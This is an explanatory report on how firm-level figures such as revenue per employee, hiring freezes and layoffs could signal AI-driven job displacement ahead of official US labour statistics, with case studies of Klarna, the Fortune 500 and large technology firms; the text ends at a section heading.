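# Firm-Level Indicators as Early Warnings of AI-Driven Labour Displacement

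## Displacement, AI exposure and the official labour statistics

Firm-level indicators are figures about individual businesses, such as sales per employee, hiring, job advertisements and payroll, that economists can use to judge how much labour those businesses need. They have drawn attention since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 because they might show artificial intelligence (AI) replacing workers before national statistics do. The United States government counts jobs every month but does not record why the number changes. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reviewed the federal sources on jobs and pay and found that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

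### Displacement

Displacement means a fall in the number of people employed to do some work. Suppose a translation agency employs 100 translators, buys an AI system and finds that 80 people can now handle its orders. It can lay off 20 translators, or announce a hiring freeze and wait for 20 to resign or retire. If orders are growing by a quarter, it can instead keep all 100 and not create the 25 posts it would otherwise have needed. In that last case nobody loses a job and headcount doesn't fall. The loss exists only by comparison with what the agency would have done without AI, and it falls on the people who would have been hired.

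These cases appear differently in the official data. A separation is any end of a job at a firm, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) sorts separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which include retirements and deaths. The agency's 20 layoffs would be counted as layoffs. A translator's retirement is recorded the same way whether or not the firm hires a successor, so the difference appears only in the hiring figures. A post that was never created produces no separation. According to Beech, no single federal source can reliably identify firms that shrink through attrition, which means not replacing workers who leave. Claims for unemployment insurance arrive weekly, and larger employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs, but both cover only people who lose jobs they already hold.

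### Productivity, demand and jobs

Economists separate substitution, where AI does tasks that workers did or would have been hired to do, from complementary use, where AI helps a worker with a task and does not take it over. Neither one settles what happens to employment. The link runs through a simple identity:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

Suppose an agency's 100 translators each produced 10 pages a day, or 1,000 pages in all, and AI raises each translator's output to 12.5 pages. With the same technology, the agency needs 80 translators if customers still want 1,000 pages a day, 100 if cheaper translation increases orders to 1,250 pages, and 120 if orders reach 1,500.

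For small changes, employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If competition forces the agency to pass the whole saving on in lower prices, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Employment rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. If the agency keeps the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, so job losses are more likely. Looking at firms one at a time can also be misleading, because an agency that cuts its prices may take orders from a rival, so that its own employment rises while employment in the trade as a whole falls.

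*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. The expected job cut is close to the gap between productivity and output growth, and output would have to grow by 1.4% for employment to stay the same. However, nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

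### AI exposure

Researchers rarely know which firms use AI for which work, so most start from occupations. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or of how much people already use it for that work. Most studies rely on scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team mostly at OpenAI. The team had people and the GPT-4 model rate the 19,265 tasks that O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists for 1,016 occupations. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. If this would need extra software built on top of the model, the task goes into a middle category. All other tasks count as unexposed.

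Later studies mostly use a score called β. It gives each directly exposed task 1 point, each task exposed only with extra software half a point, and all other tasks 0, then averages the points across the occupation, with core tasks counted twice. For example, a hypothetical job with ten equally weighted tasks, three directly exposed and four exposed only with extra software, has a β of (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. The average occupation scored 0.30 by the human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

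"GPTs are GPTs" defines exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects" and makes no prediction about how fast firms will adopt the technology. Its exposure figures are therefore not forecasts of job losses, though people often read them that way. If a task takes half the time, a firm could halve the staff who do it or keep them and double the output.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to measure exposure in a way that better reflects actual work. They are researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their measure, observed exposure, combines β with records of what people use Claude for. A task counts as covered if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. They then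 average the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

Data entry keyers, for example, are 67% covered, because their main task is to read source documents and type in what they find, and Claude traffic contains a good deal of automated work of that kind. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%. The figure for keyers means that some users have given Claude the kinds of tasks that fill most of a keyer's day. It does not mean that AI has taken over two thirds of the country's data entry, let alone that two thirds of keyers will lose their jobs.

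People use AI for much less than it could do. By the β measure, 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations is within AI's reach, while Anthropic's usage measure covers 33%. One task that the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed, authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, did not appear in the Claude data. The usage measure is biased because it draws on the customers of one company, who write a lot of code. It correlates slightly with the government's ten-year job projections, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of extra coverage. β alone showed no such relationship.

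Exposure scores are also less reliable than their apparent precision suggests. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the 2023 ratings describe the models of early 2023, and that much policy research still uses them unadjusted. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the same rubric to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. The ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Using the scores abroad adds further uncertainty because O\*NET describes American jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard, who study Danish firms, could include only the occupations that match cleanly between the American and international classifications. Results that depend on the choice of exposure measure deserve little trust.

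### AI adoption

Adoption is a firm's actual use of AI, which researchers measure by surveys, spending or the skills the firm asks for. A firm's adoption can be higher or lower than its exposure would suggest. An accountancy practice whose staff never use AI has not adopted it, even though most of their occupations are highly exposed. A builder's merchant may use AI to set prices while employing mostly drivers and warehouse staff, whose exposure is low.

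Estimates of AI adoption vary widely, mostly because they count different things. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work around the same time, some of them presumably without their employer's knowledge. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms across four countries used AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, though those data seem to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably not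 typical American firms.

Even a perfect yes-or-no measure of AI adoption would not show how firms use AI, which is the important part for studying displacement. A firm that drafts its newsletter with AI would give the same answer as one that uses AI to run its call centre.

### Event studies and pre-trends

Once they have exposure scores, researchers usually run an event study, which compares two groups period by period before and after an event. The event is usually the release of ChatGPT, and the groups are workers in more and less exposed occupations. Researchers set the gap between the groups to zero just before the event and track how it changes.

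Suppose employment in both groups is indexed to 100 in October 2022, and two years later the exposed group is at 97 and the other at 103, a gap of minus 6 points. If the two groups had moved in step in the years before, the gap is some evidence that something that arrived around the time of ChatGPT's release hurt the exposed occupations. But suppose the exposed group had already lost 3 points against the other in the year before October 2022. That trend, continued for two more years, would also produce a gap of minus 6, so it would account for the whole gap without ChatGPT. A gap that was already opening before the event is called a pre-trend, and it is the first thing to look for in any chart of this kind.

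According to a research review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was public. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better than AI did.

The absence of a pre-trend does not rule out confounders, which are causes other than AI that would produce the same movement. One that arrived in late 2022 would look just like an effect of ChatGPT. The risk is considerable because exposed and unexposed workers differ greatly in pay and education. When Anthropic's researchers compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, the exposed group earned 47% more and was nearly four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. Any shock that falls mainly on well-paid office work will therefore open a gap between the two groups.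 The finding that young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground since 2022 rests on event studies of this type, so its reliability depends heavily on the quality of the comparison.

The date of ChatGPT's release is also a poor match for the timing of AI adoption, because firms took up AI over years and most had not done so by the end of 2025. A true effect should build slowly as adoption grows, so a sharp drop in early 2023 would be suspicious.

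### What the official sources measure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau run the main American surveys and keep the main records. The table draws on Beech, the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), and the agencies' release dates. "Delay" means the time from the end of the period covered to publication.

| Source | What it counts | Delay | Occupation? | Age? | AI use? |
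|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People in work, out of work or not looking, from a monthly household survey | Under a month | Yes, but thin for single occupations | Yes | No |
| Current Employment Statistics (CES) | Jobs on employers' payrolls, monthly | Under a month | No, industry only | No | No |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires and separations, monthly | About five weeks | No, industry only | No | No |
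| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | Jobs and pay in nearly all employers' payroll-tax filings | Several months | No, industry only | No | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations, from records that link workers to employers | From four months to over a year | No, industry only | Yes | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Jobs and pay by occupation, yearly | About a year | Yes | No | No |
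| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Businesses' answers about their condition and plans, every two weeks | Under three weeks | No | No | Yes |

The fast sources classify jobs by what the employer sells (industry), while AI affects jobs according to what the worker does (occupation). If every insurer halved its data entry staff and hired the same number of salespeople, the payroll survey would show no change in employment. The household survey records occupation and age, but its sample is better suited to broad groups than to a single occupation such as programming, which limits the effects it can detect.

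JOLTS comes closest to distinguishing layoffs from unfilled posts, because it measures hires and separations directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects it from about 21,000 establishments, too small a sample to reveal much about narrow industries. The payroll-tax census is built from returns that nearly all employers must file by law, and it covers over 95% of nonfarm payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. However, data from these filings can take months to appear. For one series built from them, on jobs gained and lost at growing and shrinking businesses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) scheduled the figures for January to March 2026 for 28 October.

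The QWI should be useful here because they show hires by workers' age within an industry. A companion series on moves between jobs separates people aged 19 to 21 from those aged 22 to 24, roughly the ages at which entry-level hiring happens. The publication delay is hard to determine. Beech gives four to six months for the underlying records, but when the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) announced the QWI release for the first quarter of 2026, the hires it highlighted dated from the last quarter of 2024. The job-moves series that the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) published a quarter later appears to stop in mid-2025. For national comparisons, it is safer to assume a delay of a year.

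Only the yearly occupation survey counts jobs by detailed occupation from employers' reports, but its design makes short-term change hard to measure. Each estimate pools three years of responses, so the Congressional Research Service advises measuring change only over three-year periods. This calls for caution about a result that made news in May 2026. Parker reported in *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers highly exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. The two estimates share most of their responses, so the true one-year change could be much larger or smaller. New kinds of work take even longer to appear in the statistics. "Data scientist" became an official occupation only in 2018, and the next revision of the list is due for use in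 2028.

BTOS is the only source in the table that covers AI. The Census Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The plans firms report in the survey have some value as a forecast. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with that.

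Its figures are hard to compare over time, however, because the question has changed twice. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about "any of its business functions", measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, which is not evidence of a surge in adoption. In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. This second change seems to have affected the headline figure less. In the census figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the rate was 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. But more businesses now answer that they do not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

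The Census Bureau has also twice asked businesses directly how AI had affected their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the round from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% saw no change. The results were similar two years earlier. This is the most direct official evidence available, and it suggests very little displacement so far. However, the figures count businesses and do not show how many jobs each one added or cut. The bureau also does not publish the answers alongside data on what happened to those firms' workers. The Congressional Research Service says the answers could be linked to employment records, and Beech regards the lack of such a link as one of the main gaps in the system.

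### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator from firms is worth having only if it does something these sources cannot. Four questions apply to each one.

The three cases at the translation agency help to check whether an indicator moves when AI replaces workers. A count of layoffs responds to only one of them. Hiring figures respond when the agency doesn't replace someone who leaves. They may also respond when it never creates a post, but only if the researcher has a good idea of how much hiring to expect.

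An early-warning indicator of AI-driven displacement should stay steady when AI is not displacing workers. Job openings and hires, however, fall in every downturn, whatever the state of technology. An indicator that drops whenever interest rates rise will raise many false alarms, making a true one hard to pick out.

An indicator's lead time is how long before official statistics it shows a change, and it depends heavily on which statistic the indicator is compared with. An indicator can be only weeks ahead of the monthly payroll count, but even a slow private dataset could be well ahead of the occupation survey, which has a year's delay and pools three years of answers.

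Identifying the cause of job losses is the hardest of the four problems, and asking employers does not solve it. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked firms why they had carried out mass layoffs, they attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year from 2004 to 2011 to work moving abroad. Later research, which the Congressional Research Service compares with that figure, linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a factory can lose its customers to a Chinese competitor without moving any work abroad. A translation agency could likewise lose its customers to a rival that uses AI, lay off half its staff, and truthfully report that it uses no AI.

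## Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee is a firm's sales in a period divided by its headcount. Listed companies publish both numbers, so anyone can calculate it. Unlike a count of layoffs, it also responds to attrition and to posts that are never created. If the translation agency raises output per translator by a quarter and keeps its prices the same, sales per translator rise by a quarter whether it lays people off, doesn't replace those who leave, or grows without hiring. But the ratio also rises for many other reasons, and a firm's accounts often don't show which one applies.

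### Prices, output and bought-in work

Sales are price times quantity, so the ratio has two parts:

revenue per employee = price × (output ÷ headcount)

For small changes, growth in revenue per employee is roughly price growth plus growth in output per worker. If a firm's revenue per employee rises by 6% in a year when its prices rise by 4%, output per worker has grown by about 2%, and only that 2% affects how many people the firm needs.

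Even output per worker can mislead, because firms buy in a lot of their work. A firm that moves its call centre to a contractor removes the staff from its headcount but keeps the sales. Value added per worker is a better measure. Value added is sales minus everything the firm buys from other firms, so the contractor's fee reduces it at the same time as the headcount falls, and the ratio changes much less than revenue per employee does. However, American companies seldom report value added, and outsiders can rarely work it out, because published accounts tend to mix wages and purchases under headings such as "cost of sales".

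### Five causes of the same rise

Suppose a firm has sales of $100m and 500 staff, or $200,000 per employee. It buys $40m of goods and services from other firms, which leaves value added of $60m, or $120,000 per employee. Each event in the table raises revenue per employee to $250,000. The table assumes that the AI system costs $2m a year and that the contractor charges $10m. It also assumes that suppliers keep their prices the same when the firm raises its own, that purchases grow in proportion to volume, and that the business unit the firm sells off accounted for $5m of its purchases.

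| Event | Sales | Staff | Value added per worker | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 100 staff | $100m | 400 | $145,000 | Staff by occupation, and what the firm uses AI for |
| Prices rise 25% | $125m | 500 | $170,000 | Units sold, or the firm's own prices |
| 100 jobs go to a contractor | $100m | 400 | $125,000 | Spending on outside services, and the contractor's staff |
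| Volume grows 25% without hiring | $125m | 500 | $150,000 | Units sold, hours worked, and past hiring at similar growth |
| Firm sells a unit with 200 staff and $25m of sales | $75m | 300 | $133,000 | Sales and staff for each unit |

Sales and headcount are the same whether AI or a contractor takes over the 100 jobs. Value added per worker distinguishes the two cases, since it rises by 21% with AI but only 4% with the contractor. But an increase doesn't rule out the price rise, which raises value added per worker by 42% because the whole extra $25m counts as value added.

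When the firm sells a unit, nobody's work changes. The 300 remaining employees also brought in $250,000 each before the sale, and comparing the remaining units with their own figures from a year earlier would show this.

Growth without hiring is the hardest case to interpret. At its old ratio, the firm would have needed 625 people for the larger volume, so AI may have displaced 125 workers the firm would otherwise have hired. But idle staff may have absorbed the extra work, or employees may have worked longer hours. The AI case is also uncertain, because a firm that cut 100 surplus managers without using any AI would report nearly the same figures.

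### Pricing power

A firm has pricing power if it can raise prices without losing many customers. Economists usually measure this by the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Suppose the firm makes a product for $80 and sells it for $100, a markup of 1.25. If its costs rise to $100 and it charges $125, the markup is still 1.25, and inflation alone has raised revenue per employee by 25%. If its costs stay at $80 and it charges $125, the markup rises to 1.56 and revenue per employee again rises by 25%, but this time the extra money is profit.

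The usual remedy is to deflate the ratio, or divide it by a price index. An index of producer prices in the firm's industry is a better choice than a consumer price index, which covers what households buy. It removes industry-wide inflation, but not the effect of the firm's own pricing power. If industry prices rose by 10% while this firm's rose by 25%, the deflated ratio would be $250,000 ÷ 1.10, or about $227,000. The apparent 14% gain in productivity would come entirely from the firm raising its prices more than its rivals did. Removing it requires data on the firm's own prices or unit sales. Value added needs separate deflators for sales and purchases, because their prices can change at different rates.

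The ratio can also fail to show displacement if revenue isn't adjusted for price changes. Suppose competition forces the translation agency to pass its whole saving on to customers. Pages per translator rise by 25% and the price per page falls by 20%, so revenue per translator stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), although the agency needs a fifth fewer translators for the same work. AI could therefore replace many people in a competitive industry while the published ratio stayed flat.

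Profit margins offer a partial check, since they should rise if a firm increases its markup or keeps what it saves on payroll. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), by the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that margins at large American companies outside technology were flat, cyclical or worse, despite heavy spending on AI. This is evidence against large gains from either source outside technology, though firms may have passed savings on to customers or spent them on AI.

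### The Fortune 500

Fortune magazine ranks the 500 largest American companies by revenue each year. Zillman (2026), in *Record revenues. Record profits. Record revenue per employee*, reported that the companies on the 2026 list had record revenue of $687,094 per employee. Their combined revenue rose 5% to $21 trillion, while their headcount fell by 301,049 to 30.5 million. Since 1995, when Fortune first included service companies, headcount had fallen only during or after recessions, so the figures look like a sign of displacement.

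However, the whole fall comes from changes in which companies are on the list, according to the breakdown in the same article. The 22 companies that left had employed 659,640 people, and the 22 that replaced them employed 317,414, a difference of 342,226. The companies that stayed added 41,177 employees. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, employed 252,500 of the people at the companies that left. It dropped off the list because a private equity firm bought it, and the purchase did not itself eliminate any jobs.

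Headcount at the companies that stayed on the list still grew by only 0.1%, even though Dick's Sporting Goods added 31,050 people in the year it bought the chain Foot Locker. AI is only one possible explanation for sales growing faster than staff. Revenue per employee across the whole list rose by about 6%, and inflation explains half of that if the companies' prices rose by 3%. New members also raised the ratio. Galaxy Digital, which deals in digital assets, entered the list at number 76 with 700 employees, and the next smallest employer in the top 100 has nearly eight times as many. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist whom Zillman interviewed, attributed the decades-long rise in the ratio to technology and to large firms outsourcing labour-intensive work.

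Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, avoided the problem of changing membership by following the same 475 companies through their annual reports. In Orgvue's *Myths and reality*, companies that expanded their workforce added 580,000 employees in 2025 and those that reduced it cut 543,000, so total employment rose slightly. The share of companies that increased sales with fewer staff went from 15% in 2023 to 19% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. A larger group, 40% in 2025, increased both sales and staff, and their sales grew almost twice as fast as those of the companies that cut staff (12.4% against 6.8%). This difference is weak evidence about AI, since firms with fast-growing sales have always tended to hire.

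Orgvue also concludes that firms cannot sustain growth with fewer staff, because only 2% of companies managed it three years running. But if each year's result were independent of the last, only about 0.7% would have done so (0.15 × 0.19 × 0.23). The actual figure is about three times that, though it represents only ten or so companies. The sales figures also do not appear to be adjusted for inflation, so a company that cut staff, sold slightly less and raised its prices could count as having grown. The rising share of companies that grow with fewer staff deserves attention, but it can't be read as a rise in productivity until sales are adjusted for inflation.

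### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, is among the best-known firms to link rising revenue per employee to AI. In February, Klarna (2026) announced that the figure had reached $1.24m, 3.6 times its 2022 level, while headcount had fallen by 49%. It credited "AI-enabled productivity".

These figures are consistent with Klarna's filings. Klarna had 5,527 full-time staff at the end of 2022, according to Banking Dive's summary of its listing prospectus, so a 49% cut would leave about 2,820. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the bank group beneath the listed parent company, gives 2,795 at the end of 2025. At $1.24m each, 2,820 employees would bring in about $3.5bn in annual revenue.

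However, Klarna chose a flattering headcount, the year-end figure, which was lower than the year's average because staff numbers were falling. The average was 3,027 in the bank group, or 3,336 including consultants, whom Klarna counts separately. Dividing $3.5bn by 3,336 gives about $1.05m per person.

Klarna's revenue can be split into volume and something close to a price. Volume is the value of the purchases that pass through its network, and the take rate is the share of that value Klarna earns as revenue. Volume rose by 27% from 2022 to 2024, according to the prospectus as quoted by Fintech Takes, and had grown by about 55% by 2025. The take rate was 2.3% in 2022 according to Daloopa's *Advantages, Disadvantages*, and the 2025 figures imply about 2.7%, an increase of roughly 18%. Together with the smaller headcount, these changes reproduce the company's figure:

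1.55 × 1.18 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 3.6

If headcount had stayed constant, changes in volume and the take rate would still have raised revenue per employee by more than 80%. On a log scale, where the contributions add up to the total, the fall in headcount accounts for about half of the increase.

A firm's take rate can rise because its services change, even if it doesn't charge more for the same service. Klarna has moved towards longer loans that earn interest, which bring in more revenue but cost more to fund and lead to more bad debts. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, reports that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 38% higher than a year before. Transaction costs, which cover payment processing, funding and credit losses, rose by 53%, and the margin left after them grew by only 17%. Based on year-end headcounts, revenue per employee rose by about 68% over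 that year and margin per employee by about 42%. The quarter's revenue also included a $73m gain from selling loans to investors.

This margin is closer to value added than revenue is, but it is not the same thing. It probably understated Klarna's progress at the end of 2025, because the company books expected losses on new loans immediately and earns the interest later. The margin had been growing more slowly than revenue, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was growing faster. Klarna (2026) reported that the margin grew by 42% and revenue by 27%, and its chief executive said the company measures its progress by the margin. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue growth then slowed to 12% in the third quarter.

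Klarna's most famous use of AI has little effect on its revenue per employee. In 2024 the company announced that its AI assistant could do the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Those agents worked for outside contractors, as the chief executive explained in an interview covered by Customer Experience Dive, so they were never part of Klarna's headcount. He said that the contractors moved the agents to other work and nobody lost their job. Klarna began hiring human agents again in 2025.

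Substitution of this kind should reduce spending on customer service, but much of the fall at Klarna came too early for its AI assistant to have caused it. As Fintech Takes pointed out, customer service and operations costs fell by $47m in 2023, before the assistant launched, and by $37m in 2024. Klarna had also lost 1,175 of its 5,527 staff by the end of 2023. AI may well have helped it manage with fewer people since then, and Klarna cites AI in its prospectus as a reason for the cuts, but revenue per employee alone can't show how much AI contributed.

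### Software firms and the Magnificent Seven

Poleg's *The weakening link between revenue and hiring* measures how closely headcount follows revenue at seven large technology companies. For each company, he fits a line through the logarithm of headcount against the logarithm of revenue over the past eight years. The slope is an elasticity, the percentage by which headcount rises when revenue rises by one percent. At a slope of 1, headcount and revenue grow at the same rate, so revenue per employee stays constant.

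The latest slopes are 0.25 for Oracle, 0.42 for Apple, 0.45 for Adobe, 0.48 for Microsoft, 0.61 for Alphabet, 0.62 for Meta and 0.83 for Amazon. At Oracle, 10% more revenue has accompanied about 2.5% more staff. All seven companies' slopes are at their lowest on record, and most of the decline came after 2022. Windows of seven or nine years give the same result.

A fall at all seven companies at once probably has shared causes, but AI is not the only thing the companies have in common. Several of them hired heavily from 2020 to 2022 and then cut back, and with only eight observations in each window, that episode could lower every slope. Inflation also lowers the slopes, because it raises revenue without requiring more staff. Poleg calls the measure descriptive and makes no claim about the cause.

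A similar comparison in Slok's *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (2026) showed revenue per employee rising at the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tesla) and falling at small listed companies. According to Duprey's *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, it had risen 20% since the start of 2023 to about $270,000 at the seven, and fallen 14% to $122,000 at companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The figure for the rest of the S&P 500 was about $195,000.

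These must be quarterly figures, although Duprey does not say so. GTMnow's *The Revenue Per Employee Metric*, which uses annual accounts, gives $457,000 for Amazon, by far the largest employer of the seven, and $5.14m for NVIDIA, so the group's annual average could not be as low as $270,000. Multiplying by four gives annual figures of roughly $1.08m, $780,000 and $490,000. The comparison between the groups still holds, but comparing $270,000 with the Fortune 500's $687,000 would wrongly suggest that big technology companies earn less per worker than other large firms.

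The gap reflects who sells AI more than who replaces workers with it. NVIDIA, whose chips train and run most AI models, increased its revenue by 701% and its headcount by 60% from 2022 to its latest financial year, according to GTMnow. Its revenue per employee rose fivefold because demand for its products boomed. At Salesforce, a business software company, the chief executive said that support staff fell from about 9,000 to about 5,000 as AI agents took over around half of customer interactions. Yet the company's total headcount rose by 9%, and its revenue per employee increased by only 26%, one of the two smallest gains among the ten companies GTMnow compared. Ranking firms by this ratio would therefore flag NVIDIA and miss Salesforce.

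### Studies of AI use and productivity

If AI were already letting firms do the same work with fewer people, the firms that use it most should have higher revenue per employee. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared revenue per employee across levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 and found no consistent advantage for heavier users. The gains may not have arrived yet. The paper also suggests that, outside technology, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive, which would hide a real benefit.

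*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) comes closer to a value-added approach because it relates sales to staff while holding capital and purchased materials constant. Across 49,028 yearly records of firms, 10% more AI specialists was associated with sales only about 0.12% to 0.14% higher. This estimate covers people who build AI systems, so it does not capture AI use at a firm that simply buys a subscription for its accounts department.

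The largest estimates come from *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), which measures labour productivity as value added per employee. A 1% higher predicted chance of introducing an AI-enhanced device was associated with productivity 1.6% to 1.9% higher across all firms and 0.8% to 1.0% higher at small firms. The result for large firms was not statistically significant. But these companies sell AI inside their products. If a scanner with AI sells for more, value added per employee rises even if no one's job changes, so the study is better evidence about innovation than about displacement.

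In all such comparisons, adopters may also differ from other firms before they adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's records of its business customers, found that early adopters had already invested more in intangible assets such as software and organisational know-how, so they might have had higher sales per worker even without AI.

### The case for the ratio

Revenue per employee has three advantages that few other firm-level indicators combine, though each is weaker than it sounds. The ratio is public, it goes back decades, and it rests on audited accounts. A company that exaggerates its sales also risks prosecution.

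The data are public mainly for listed companies, so a series can end abruptly when a firm is taken private, as Walgreens was. Auditors check the sales figure, but American annual reports usually give headcount outside the audited financial statements. Headcount normally covers the worldwide workforce, so a firm that moves jobs abroad may report no change. It rarely distinguishes occupations and mostly excludes contractors. Companies also differ in whether they count part-time staff in full and whether they report an average or a year-end number. Comparisons over decades are possible, but after mergers, sales of business units and outsourcing, a company may do quite different work at the end of the series than at the start.

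The ratio is also slow to update. Companies report sales every quarter, but many publish headcount only once a year, and the Fortune 500 figures that appeared in June 2026 mostly describe 2025. The monthly payroll survey had counted the same jobs long before then, though it doesn't show which firms cut them.

Revenue per employee is most useful for comparing a firm with its own past, after deflating sales and adjusting for contractors and for units bought or sold. If the adjusted ratio still jumps while headcount falls, the firm is worth a closer look, starting with which workers it has stopped hiring. A flat ratio is weaker evidence, because it can stay flat even when a firm replaces workers with AI, if the firm passes the savings on through lower prices or hires elsewhere in the business.

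## Hiring freezes and layoffs attributed to AI

When a firm's headcount falls, it has either laid people off or hired fewer people than left. Layoffs attract more attention, and employers increasingly blame them on AI, but hiring is usually easier to cut. The arithmetic is simple:

headcount next year = headcount this year − leavers + hires

### How a workforce shrinks without layoffs

Suppose a bank has 1,000 junior staff. Each year 30% of them leave, and the bank hires 300 people to replace them. It then adopts AI and cuts hiring to 240 a year. After one year it has 1,000 − 300 + 240 = 940 junior staff. After two years it has 940 − 282 + 240 = 898, and after three 898 − 269 + 240 = 869. The decline slows because fewer people leave as the workforce shrinks, and it levels off at 800, when 240 people leave and 240 join each year. The bank ends up with a fifth fewer junior staff without announcing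 any layoffs.

Hiring falls by 20% in the first year, but headcount falls by only 6% and takes about two years to fall halfway to its eventual level. The change is therefore visible in the bank's hiring figures well before it is visible in its headcount. The gap is wider where fewer people leave. If 10% of staff left each year, the bank would normally hire 100 people, and cutting that to 80 would reduce headcount by just 2% in the first year. Even a complete freeze would take nearly five years to shrink the workforce by 40%, compared with less than a year and a half if 30% left each year. A firm with low turnover therefore has to lay people off if it wants to shrink quickly.

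For most firms, a hiring freeze is a more likely first step than layoffs. It needs no severance pay or legal notice, draws little publicity, and is easy to reverse if the AI system disappoints. Executives seem to plan this way. Yotzov and colleagues asked British firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how they would reduce it, and about two-thirds of the expected reduction came from hiring fewer people. The sample was small, because only half of one month's respondents were eligible for the question.

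In a weak economy, firms that expect lower sales or find borrowing expensive also cut hiring first, and for the same reasons. A slowdown also reduces the number of leavers, because people often quit to take another job and fewer can do so when other employers stop hiring. If the share of the bank's 1,000 junior staff who leave each year drops from 30% to 24%, it needs only 240 hires instead of 300 to replace them. Its hiring has fallen by a fifth, as in the AI example, but it employs as many people as before. A fall in hiring is therefore evidence of a shrinking workforce only when combined with figures on leavers, which some payroll data provide.

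In recent years the United States has had what economists call a "low-hiring, low-firing" labour market. Unemployment can stay low in such a market because most people with jobs keep them, even while people looking for their first job struggle to find one. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers shed 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. The jobs and unemployment figures come from different surveys, and a change of 6,000 is far smaller than the margin of error. But they illustrate why the unemployment rate is a poor guide to displacement that happens when employers leave posts unfilled, since a graduate who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed.

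### What employers report

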